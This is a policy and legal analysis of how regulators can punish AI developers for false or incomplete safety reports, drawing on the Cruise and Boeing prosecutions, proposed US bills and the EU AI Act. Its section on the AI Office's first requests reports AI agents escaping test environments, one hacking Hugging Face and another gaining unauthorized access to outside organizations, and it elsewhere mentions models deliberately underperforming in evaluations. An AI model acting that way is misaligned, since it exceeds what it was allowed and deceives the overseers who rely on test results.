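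Staying silent also carries risks. The June directive followed an outsider's report, so a developer cannot keep a weakness from the government just by not mentioning it. A company that has refused to cooperate will also find it harder to persuade officials that a jailbreak is minor. The Congressional Research Service expects companies that take part to gain closer security collaboration with federal agencies, but also to face more probing questions about their training data and red-team results. Anthropic's experience is not strong evidence for either cooperation or silence. It had worked with the government for weeks before launch and still lost access to its own product, though it regained access within three weeks.

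A cautious lawyer would probably advise a developer to hand over the model and say as little as possible about it. Officials could then run their own tests, which is better than relying on a promise. They would still have to trust the developer on a few facts, such as whether the copy they received is the version it will release and whether its safeguards are switched on. The developer could know those facts for certain, so a deliberate lie about them would support a strong case under section 1001. But the government would lose the benefit of the developer's longer experience with the model. Thirty days may not be enough to reproduce months of internal testing, and officials may never think to look for the most alarming result.

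### Proposals for compulsory reports

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for replacing this arrangement with legislation in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The objection has some merit against costly testing requirements, which a company worth over a trillion dollars can meet more easily than a startup. It is much weaker against a penalty for deliberate lies, because telling the truth about tests already run costs a small company almost nothing.

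Members of Congress had already drafted reporting requirements. A June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would make developers publish risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model and report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department, usually within 15 days. Violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. A month of such fines would total $30 million, 60 times section 1001's basic maximum for an organization. The summary lists no separate penalty for false statements and no mental state that the government would have to prove. A court might treat a false risk assessment as a failure to publish the required one, but without a mental-state rule, a developer could then also be fined for an honest error.

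For three years, the draft would also override state laws aimed specifically at AI model development. It would not affect laws of general application, so states could still prosecute perjury or fraud. But the draft could override a civil fine written for AI developers, such as the one in California's SB 53.

The draft led to a narrower bill, which the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced on July 23 in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish a frontier AI framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it. Commerce would license other organizations to judge whether the largest developers' precautions are adequate. It would have to revoke an organization's license if its plan for making those judgments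 turned out to be "materially misleading or inaccurate". That standard applies regardless of intent, which is easier to defend when the penalty is losing a license than when it is prison.

The bill also deals sensibly with downstream users. It treats releasing a model's weights, or newly allowing users to fine-tune it, as a "substantial modification" when the change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The rule covers the developer's own decision to open the model, so the developer would not have to reassess the model every time someone else altered a copy.

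Under either proposal, a developer that knowingly lied in a report filed with Commerce could face prosecution under section 1001, whether or not Congress added a separate penalty. A false risk assessment posted only on the company's website would be harder to prosecute, because the prosecutor would have to connect it to a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The FRONTIER Act was still before House committees in September, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

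## Cruise and Boeing: two prosecutions over what safety regulators were told

The closest precedents for prosecuting an AI developer over a safety report are the federal cases against Cruise, a robotaxi company in which General Motors held a majority stake, and the aircraft maker Boeing. Prosecutors charged both companies over incomplete accounts to safety regulators, though not under section 1001 or for perjury. Neither company went to trial, but the cases left detailed records of who inside each company knew what, and when. A prosecutor would need the same kind of evidence against an AI developer.

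### The Cruise crash and the missing 20 feet

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, ran over her and stopped. The car did not detect her underneath it. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

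The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, required Cruise to report such a crash within a day and update the report on the tenth day. On the form, NHTSA asked for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", according to its *Consent Order*. Cruise left the dragging out of both its initial report and its ten-day report. It first described the dragging in a report on November 3.

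Much of the company knew by the time Cruise filed the first report. The times below come from the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

| October 3, 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineering director tells an internal channel with 77 members that the car may have moved with the woman underneath |
| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 employees attend a crisis meeting that discusses the dragging |
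| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss it and decide not to change the company's public account |
| 9:05 a.m. | Staff prepare to brief NHTSA; notes record a senior lawyer's view that the dragging is the "biggest issue candidly" |
| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs NHTSA, and nobody mentions the dragging |
| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files the one-day report |

The paralegal who drafted the report told investigators that he had not known about the dragging. He sent his draft for approval to three people, including the senior lawyer from the 9:05 meeting and another lawyer who had attended the NHTSA briefing. One edit changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding the dragging to the report.

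Cruise let the paralegal decide alone whether there was anything new to include in the ten-day report. He asked colleagues for updates on the incident, particularly on the woman's condition. One replied, "Unfortunately no." That colleague meant only her condition, but the paralegal thought the reply answered both questions and told NHTSA there were no updates.

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It blamed poor leadership and coordination, and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Cruise had sent NHTSA the video and shown it to San Francisco's police and fire departments, which supports that conclusion. But an employee who attended a separate briefing for California's Department of Motor Vehicles reportedly said afterwards something like "we dodged a bullet", because the officials had not noticed the dragging.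 The firm's conclusion deserves some caution because its investigators were working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators.

Some employees believed the report had to describe only the collision. That might explain how lawyers who knew of the dragging could approve the draft without meaning to deceive anyone. But as the investigators noted, that belief is hard to reconcile with a form that asked for "post-crash details".

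### The charge, and why the video did not prevent it

In November 2024, prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to NHTSA "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The offense, section 1519 of Title 18, requires both that intent and a knowing falsification, so an honest or careless mistake is not enough. An individual can receive up to 20 years in prison, four times the usual maximum under section 1001. The law firm Dykema's announcement of a seminar, *Do the Charges Fit the Crime?* (2025), raised the possibility that courts will narrow section 1519, because the Supreme Court had recently narrowed a similar offense in *Fischer v. United States*.

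Cruise had tried to show NHTSA the video at the morning briefing. The presenter's internet connection kept failing, and he paused the video after the impact to answer questions and never resumed it. Employees had planned to rely on the video rather than describe what it showed, and they said nothing about the part the officials had missed.

The charge concerned the written report, so supplying the video did not make the report complete. The Department of Justice recounts the failed attempt to show the video and its later delivery, then faults Cruise for not correcting the report. The reasons it lists for settling include the internal investigation, Cruise's cooperation and the departure of the employees responsible, but not the video.

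At a trial, the video would have mattered more to intent. Cruise sent it to NHTSA an hour before filing the report, which a company trying to hide the dragging would not usually do. NHTSA found the dragging in the video, and an official raised it with Cruise on October 13. Prosecutors could have replied that Cruise hoped to influence how officials understood the crash, even if it could not keep the facts from them. No jury considered either argument, because Cruise accepted responsibility under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it while the company meets certain conditions.

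Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine and agreed to three years of conditions, including a safety compliance program and annual reports. It had already agreed in September to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty. The civil penalty was larger but easier to justify, because NHTSA had to show only that Cruise violated the agency's reporting order, not that it intended to obstruct.

Cruise's other losses were far greater than the fine. California suspended its driverless permit three weeks after the crash, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. The chief executive and a co-founder resigned, and Cruise fired nine executives and cut a quarter of its workforce, according to Claims Journal's *GM Self-Driving Unit Cruise Admits to Submitting False Report, Will Pay Fine* (2024). General Motors also settled with the woman for at least $8 million. An AI company that sells to governments,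 or needs their permission to operate, might fear losing trust more than being fined.

### Boeing: a true description that became false

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than the previous 737, and they made the plane's nose pitch up during a high-speed wind-up turn. Pilots fly this sharp corkscrew maneuver to certify an aircraft, and airline passengers should never experience it. To correct the problem, Boeing created the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail.

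As first designed, MCAS could activate only in that maneuver, at about Mach 0.6 to 0.8. Boeing later extended the range down to Mach 0.2, according to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), whose statement of facts Boeing accepted as true. MCAS could then activate at nearly any speed the aircraft flew, including just after takeoff.

Two groups at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) needed to know about the change. Boeing told the group that decided whether the aircraft was airworthy, but not the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decided how much training pilots needed.

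Boeing wanted the training group to require no more than Level B training, which a pilot could complete in a few hours on a computer or tablet. Requiring Level D, which generally meant time in a full-flight simulator, would have made the aircraft less attractive to airlines. In 2014 one of Boeing's technical pilots, who dealt with the training group, wrote that nothing could jeopardize Level B. Another joked about taking the blame for costing Boeing "tens of millions of dollars".

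In June 2015, that second pilot and other employees told the training group that MCAS worked only in high-speed, wind-up turns. This was accurate because Boeing had not yet expanded MCAS. In August 2016 the group provisionally chose Level B, unaware that Boeing had since expanded it. The pilot noted at the time that the approval assumed no significant changes to the aircraft's systems.

On November 15, 2016, the same pilot was flying a simulator when MCAS appeared to activate at low speed. "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)," he wrote to his colleague, who replied that it wasn't a lie because nobody had told them. The colleague had a point under the distinctions the law usually draws, because if neither man had known about the change, their statements to the FAA until then were honest errors or, at worst, careless ones.

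According to Boeing's admissions, the pilot did not mention the change when an FAA employee asked about the simulator flight. Around that time, a senior Boeing engineer confirmed to him that MCAS could operate outside the original maneuver. A week after the flight, the pilot proposed deleting MCAS from the FAA's draft training report because it was "outside normal operating envelope". He repeated the request in January 2017. The FAA published the report that July with Level B training and no mention of MCAS, which was also left out of airlines' manuals.

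A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. The FAA's training group learned of MCAS's wider operating range only after the Indonesian crash. In 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit attributed both crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*).

### Boeing's admissions and Mark Forkner's acquittal

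In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States under section 371 of Title 18. That offense covers agreements to obstruct an agency's lawful work by dishonest means. Boeing's admissions refer to "misleading statements, half-truths, and omissions", which shows that section 371 can cover conduct that a narrower statute, such as the one in *Thompson*, does not. But the offense requires at least two people who agree to deceive, so it would not cover an AI company's officer who acted alone in misleading a regulator.

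Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement. Of this, $1.77 billion was for airlines that lost money when regulators grounded the aircraft, $500 million was for the families of the dead, and $243.6 million was a criminal fine. The fine equaled Boeing's estimated saving from avoiding simulator training. A fine that only takes back the gain would not by itself deter a company that saw a fair chance of escaping detection.

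The agreement does not name the two pilots. Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, who had been the 737 MAX's chief technical pilot and had written the "unknowingly" message. A grand jury indicted him in October 2021. The judge dismissed two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts before trial. In March 2022, a jury in Fort Worth deliberated for less than two hours and acquitted Forkner of the remaining four counts, all of wire fraud.

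Forkner's lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes and that he was a scapegoat. They had also argued that the chat described a malfunctioning simulator. The chat gives the second argument some support, because Forkner attributed the explanation to a simulator engineer and added "at least that's what" the engineer "thinks is happening". A summary can make the message look like a confession, but the full text can be read as a puzzled report of a simulator fault.

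Forkner's acquittal did not settle whether the FAA had been told the truth. Juries do not explain acquittals, and wire fraud required prosecutors to prove a scheme to obtain money or property, in this case from airlines, while the charge against Boeing concerned interference with the FAA. Boeing's admissions also did not bind Forkner, who was not a party to its agreement. Still, Boeing had accepted that the facts proved its guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and the only jury to hear a case built on much the same events acquitted its central figure. Companies settle for many reasons besides guilt, including to avoid the uncertainty of a trial and to keep selling aircraft, so a settlement is weak evidence of what prosecutors could have proved.

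### The case against the company after 2021

In May 2024, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to build an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty to the original charge, but Judge Reed O'Connor did not approve the deal. In May 2025, the Department of Justice offered Boeing a non-prosecution agreement and asked the judge to dismiss the case.

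Under the new agreement, Boeing promised to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures. It could choose its own compliance consultant and would have no independent monitor (Fortune (2025)). The department argued that a jury might spare Boeing any further punishment (Fortune (2025)), which was a reasonable worry after Forkner's acquittal.

O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He agreed with the families' lawyers that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to FlightGlobal, but found that prosecutors had not acted in bad faith and had given adequate reasons. The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge on March 31, 2026, holding that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. Prosecutors can still revive the charge if Boeing breaches the new agreement.

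After more than five years, Boeing had admitted a serious crime and agreed to pay billions of dollars, but had not been convicted in the case. Regulators who hope prosecution will deter false reports about AI should expect a similarly slow and uncertain process, especially since AI models change much faster than aircraft.

### Whose knowledge belongs to the company

American courts disagree about whether a company can know something that no single employee fully knows. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for not reporting large cash withdrawals, accepting that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another appeals court refused to combine pieces of innocent knowledge held by different employees to establish that a contractor had knowingly made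 false claims to the government.

Combining what different employees knew is easier to defend than combining what they intended. If one employee knows that a report is incomplete and another sends it, it does not follow that anyone meant to deceive the reader.

Prosecutors relied on particular people at Boeing who knew the truth and hid it, so they did not need the broad theory. The charge dated the conspiracy from November 2016, when, according to the admissions, the pilots who dealt with the FAA's training group learned that MCAS had changed. Engineers had made the change before August, so under the broad theory the company knew before November that the group was relying on a false description. Forkner's acquittal suggests how hard it can be to prove that a particular person knew the truth and hid it, even with a chat message as evidence.

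Knowledge was easier to establish at Cruise, because the dragging was a physical event and employees had discussed it in writing and in large meetings. The difficult question was why they left it out. The drafter apparently knew too little to have intended to deceive anyone, so a trial would probably have focused on the lawyers who received the draft.

### Testers, managers and government liaison staff

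Suppose an AI company's testers watch a model take control of a simulated network, but the company's liaison officer, who has not heard about it, writes to the government that no test produced a successful attack. If nobody who handled the letter knew about the result, the company's position resembles Boeing's before the simulator flight. The company may owe a civil penalty under a strict rule, but a prosecutor would struggle to show a deliberate lie.

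If a manager who has read the test results approves the letter, the company is much closer to Cruise's position. The officer's innocence does not protect the manager. If the officer learns about the test a month later and then repeats the original assurance, the Boeing case becomes the better comparison, because the officer made the first statement by mistake but now knows it is false.

A company could avoid most of these problems by asking the people who ran the tests whether each official statement leaves out anything important. At Cruise, more than 100 people could have answered. A company that deliberately kept its liaison staff away from bad results would invite comparison with Pentalpha, which hid its copying from its own lawyer in the *Global-Tech* case. Nothing in Quinn Emanuel's findings suggests that Cruise chose a paralegal because he was uninformed.

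Sending the government a huge file is not a safe substitute either. An AI developer that delivers thousands of pages of test logs, with one alarming run somewhere in the middle, has done something similar to what Cruise did when it sent its video. The file may help show good faith, but a summary that omits the run can still be false if the agency asked for every serious result. The agency therefore needs to ask precisely. Cruise's silence was a violation because NHTSA had asked for "post-crash details", and a form for AI developers could similarly ask for the most dangerous result in any test.

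A company that tells one official the truth can still be liable for deceiving another. Boeing staff told the FAA's airworthiness group about MCAS. That disclosure did not excuse the deception of the FAA's training group, but prosecutors counted it among their reasons for not imposing an independent monitor. An AI company might similarly tell a federal testing agency about a dangerous result but omit it from a report to a state attorney general.

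Spoken briefings can also lead to disputes over what officials were told or shown. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video it saw ended before the dragging. Most of the Cruise employees at that meeting remembered showing the full version, and a forensic search of the presenter's computer could not establish which account was right. A short written statement of what a company told officials would protect an honest company as well as the regulator.

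### Where aircraft software is a poor guide

Boeing's engineers chose the speeds at which MCAS could activate, so someone at the company knew about the wider range before any aircraft flew with it. The pilot could check by asking a senior engineer. An AI developer often has nobody to ask; for example, nobody at Moonshot set the level of hacking skill that Kimi gained from general training.

The Boeing prosecutors could point to a design change and then to the day the pilots discovered it. It is harder to say when an AI company "learned" of a capability. A model may have had the ability since its release, and the first sign may be three apparent successes in 300 attempts, scored by software that sometimes makes mistakes. A tester who suspects a real ability and a manager who suspects a grading error may both be sincere. It would be false, or at least misleading, for the manager to write "we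 have seen no successes". But if the manager reports the three runs and writes "we doubt that the model can do this", prosecutors would have little basis for a case, even if the tester turns out to be right.

The Boeing comparison works better when a developer deliberately changes its product, for instance by adding a web browser or allowing a model to work for a day instead of an hour. Employees know about such a change when they make it and can tell the regulator that earlier tests no longer describe the product, though they may need new tests to learn what the change did. The comparison is weaker when a stranger modifies a copy of an open model, because airlines did not modify MCAS after buying the aircraft, and the developer may not know that the model has been changed.

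Cruise is therefore the more useful precedent for most reports about AI models. Like the dragging, a test run leaves logs and witnesses, so prosecutors can ask who had seen the result when the company filed its report. They don't first have to establish everything the model could do.

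## The EU AI Act: fines for careless as well as deliberate misinformation

Prosecutors charged Cruise with intending to influence a federal investigation, although the employee who drafted its report apparently knew too little to deceive anyone. Under the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, a regulator doesn't have to prove intent. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine an AI company that carelessly gives it false or incomplete information. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, so a developer can't excuse an uninformed answer by saying it hadn't tested its model.

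### How the Commission gets its information

The Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to "providers", the companies that develop such models and put them on the EU market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the rules apply wherever the company is based. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation on each model, including evaluation results, and give it to the Commission on request.

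Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

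The Commission can also ask for information that the provider has never written down. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 91* lets it request anything necessary to assess whether the provider is complying with the Act. Each request must specify what the Commission wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains "fully responsible" for what they write. A company that withheld facts from its lawyer, as Pentalpha did, would therefore still be responsible for the answer.

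If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission may demand the model's weights, the computers that host it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. American officials can't demand any of this from a company that declines to join the voluntary framework of June 2026.

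The Commission may not have enough staff to use these powers. Before they took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In an open letter summarized by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three civil society groups warned that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results and other claims.

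### What Articles 101 and 99(5) punish

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the Commission finds that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". The grounds for a fine are breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a request, refusing access to a model, or supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The article does not provide for prison terms or for penalties against the officer who signed the submission.

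"Incomplete" and "misleading" cover half-truths that American criminal law may miss. Patrick Thompson, the former Chicago alderman, would have had a much weaker defense under this wording. Article 101 also does not require the error to be material, though the Commission must consider the gravity of the infringement and set a proportionate fine.

It is somewhat unclear whether Article 101 covers false information that nobody requested. The article mentions false information in the same clause as requests under Article 91, so a provider could argue that the clause does not cover documents it volunteered. The Commission could reply that a misleading risk assessment breaches the provider's other duties even if nobody asked for it.

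Article 99(5) instead applies to answers given to national authorities, which supervise most AI products, and to notified bodies, the organizations that certify some high-risk products before sale. myctrl.tools' *Article 99.5* reproduces its text.

| | Article 101 | Article 99(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information | The Commission | National authorities and notified bodies |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher |
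| Maximum for small companies | The same | Whichever of the two is lower |
| Mental state in the text | Intention or negligence | None, although authorities consider it when they set the fine |

The last row may overstate the difference. The EU's data protection law has a similar list of factors for setting fines, and in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) the EU's Court of Justice held that the law permits fines only for intentional or negligent breaches. A court could well read Article 99(5) the same way.

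Before imposing a fine under Article 101, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply must be correct, complete and not misleading. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, and can reopen a case it closed because of false information.

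### The first requests, August to December 2026

Providers of new models have had to comply with the Act since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026, when it gained powers to demand information, inspect models and impose fines. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor, providers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, and the AI Office still prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues".

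The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they guard against theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

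The most serious inquiries concern two incidents from the summer, in which AI agents escaped their testing environments. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which summarizes a Euronews report, both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more details, including the number of incidents and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments.

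Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By December 6 it had not announced a fine, and the press reports do not suggest that either company gave a false answer.

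Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Even if a test was exempt, the Commission could plausibly fine the company for a false answer about it, because the Commission needs to know what happened in the test to decide whether the exemption applies. The company would argue that the Commission had no power to ask. No court has ruled on the point.

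### What negligence means when nobody knows the answer

The Act does not define negligence. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, the Court of Justice said that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, whether or not it actually realized this. The regulator does not have to show that the company's management knew. If the Court takes the same approach to the AI Act, the Commission could avoid much of the American dispute over whose knowledge counts as the company's. Under that approach, Boeing probably could not have defended itself by saying that its engineers had not told its pilots about the change to MCAS.

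The Commission has already fined a company for a careless statement about what its technology could do. When Facebook was buying WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced plans to link users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. In 2017 the Commission found that the matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. It concluded that Facebook had been at least negligent and fined it €110 million under the EU's merger rules. The false answer had not changed the Commission's decision to approve the merger.

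That was a relatively easy case because people at Facebook knew the truth. At an AI provider, there may be nobody who knows it, so the Commission would have to ask how a careful provider would have reached and worded its answer. A provider could be careless in its testing, by testing the model without the web search it sells with it. It could be careless in its reporting, by letting an uninformed employee write the answer, as Cruise did. It could also be careless in its wording, by saying that the model "cannot" do something when it has only failed in 300 attempts.

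A provider that tested the model with the best methods known at the time, and described the limits of its tests, was not negligent even if its statement turns out to be wrong.

### What the Code of Practice expects

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes good testing more fully. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined. A provider that does not follow the Code has to show that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

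The Code's Safety and Security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, requires signatories to assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must elicit the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant malicious users could, using methods such as fine-tuning, better prompts, more computing power and added tools. They must also test the model with the kinds of tools customers are likely to connect to it, and reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms.

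This makes the required effort depend partly on how the provider releases the model. If the provider hosts the model and doesn't let users fine-tune it, the relevant attacker might have only prompts and tools. If the weights are public, the provider should normally assume that the attacker can train the model further. OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous is close to what the Code describes.

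Under the Code, providers should also use large enough samples, measure statistical power, and repeat tests under different conditions. A provider that ran a laboratory trial as small as the one with 153 novices would therefore need to explain how likely the trial was to miss a real effect. Signatories must generally use independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff.

Before release, each signatory sets its own limits for acceptable risk, with a safety margin for weak elicitation and later improvements. It then sends the AI Office a Model Report, in which it must explain why it considers the risk acceptable, how large the margin is, and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgment. If the signatory later has reason to think its justification no longer holds, it must update the report. This correction rule is better than SB 1047's because the duty begins when the signatory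 discovers the problem.

The Code does not define negligence, but a provider that ignored the Code without a good substitute would find it hard to claim it had been careful. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take a provider's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But the Code gives no figure for how large a safety margin should be, and "state of the art" changes with every new technique, so two competent providers could still disagree about whether a model was tested enough.

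### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out that figure, the cutoff is a third of the Act's own threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. The guidelines do not bind the courts. The table applies the guidelines to a model that its developer trained with 10^26 operations.

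| What another company does | Its position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Connects the model to a search tool and sells the result | Not a model provider, but may be the provider of an AI system |
| Fine-tunes it with 10^24 operations (1%) | Not a model provider |
| Retrains it with 4 × 10^25 operations (40%) | Provider of a new model with systemic risk; must notify the Commission and evaluate the model |
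| Builds it into software that screens job applicants | May be the provider of a high-risk system, with most duties starting in December 2027 |

For a model of this size, the EU threshold is close to the limit of 3 × 10^25 operations in SB 1047's June 2024 amendments. Unlike that limit, it rises with the size of the original model. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would reach it.

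The most worrying modifications fall far below the threshold at which a modifier becomes the model's provider. Somebody who removes a model's safeguards for a few dollars does not reach it, and neither does a company that uses any of most of the cheap techniques Davidson and colleagues reviewed. The original provider has to anticipate such changes, because the Code requires it to test the model as a capable attacker would. This seems fair, since the provider can test them before release.

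The rule works less well for broad retraining that uses, say, 10 percent of the original computing power. A company that retrains a model this way has no duty under Article 55 to evaluate the result, even if the training raises the model's hacking ability as much as Moonshot's did. A test based on changes in capability would cover this case better than one based on computing power, but a company would have to evaluate its modified model to learn whether the rule applied.

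The Act also requires a model provider to tell companies that build on its model what the model can do and what its limits are. The original provider of an AI system may also have to help a company that turns it into a high-risk system. *Chapter XII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu marks breaches of that duty to help as an addition to the list of infringements that carry fines.

### Does punishing only lies reward ignorance?

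The main argument for the EU's design is that a law against only knowing falsehoods gives companies a reason to avoid learning bad news. Suppose a test costs *c* and has a probability *p* of revealing a danger, and acting on that discovery would cost *D* in delays and safeguards. Testing then has an expected cost of *c* + *pD*. A company that doesn't test avoids this cost and can truthfully say it knows of no danger, so it faces no penalty under a law that punishes only lies.

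Now add a duty to test. If the regulator has a probability *q* of catching a company that skipped the test, and imposes a fine *F*, testing is the cheaper choice when

$$qF > c + pD$$

In an invented example, a test costs €2 million and has a 10 percent chance of a bad result that would cost €100 million to deal with, so the expected cost of testing is €12 million. A provider with €20 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of €600 million, so a 2 percent chance of that fine is enough to make testing worthwhile. For a provider with €200 million in turnover, the maximum is €15 million and the chance has to exceed 80 percent. The AI Office's whistleblower tool, which Mätzler mentions, should make detection more likely.

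In *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell show that companies may investigate their products less when they have to disclose what they find, since they can no longer keep bad results to themselves. The interim reporting rule in the 2023 American executive order had this weakness.

The duty to test and the negligence standard depend on each other. Without the duty, "we did not test for this" would be a true and complete answer. If only knowing lies were punishable, a provider could avoid punishment by running a weak test and sincerely reporting that it had found nothing. Together, the two rules also cover an executive who thinks a danger unlikely and declines to investigate, which the willful blindness test does not. For a model with systemic risk, declining to investigate would almost certainly breach Article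 55.

The calculation exaggerates the temptation because it leaves out companies' other reasons to test. Anthropic and OpenAI ran expensive tests and published unwelcome results before any regulator could fine them for failing to do so, because they feared lawsuits, cared about their reputations and sincerely wanted to know the results, among other reasons. The rule matters most for companies that have weaker reasons to test, or that are falling behind and want to release a model quickly.

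### Objections: hindsight, over-reporting and small companies

The most serious objection is hindsight bias. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, reports an experiment based on a real flood case. They asked some people whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood, and three-quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify them. Others were told that the city had not taken the precautions and that a flood had happened, and a majority of them judged the city negligent. Instructions meant to correct the bias had no significant effect.

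After an AI disaster, the Commission would read a provider's test logs in much the same way, and three doubtful successes in 300 attempts might look like an obvious warning. Model Reports give some protection because they are written before the disaster and record what the provider tested, what it found and how uncertain it was. Officials can compare that record with what other careful providers were doing at the same time. An evaluator who had not been told about the disaster could make the comparison more fairly, but the Act does not require this.

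Providers may also respond by reporting too much. Since the Commission can fine them for an incomplete answer, a cautious lawyer will want to send every log and hedge every conclusion, and 40 safety staff can't read everything. The Commission can reduce the problem by asking narrow questions.

The cost to smaller companies is harder to dismiss. Few of them train models with more than 10^25 operations, so most avoid the expensive testing duties. The Code also exempts a provider from outside evaluation if its model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed the full process. But falling computing costs will bring more companies over the threshold, and Article 101 lacks the lower cap for small companies that applies to fines under Article 99(5). A startup with €10 million in turnover could be fined up to €100,000 for misleading a national authority and up to €15 million for misleading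 the Commission, though fines must be proportionate, which should keep the latter well below the maximum.

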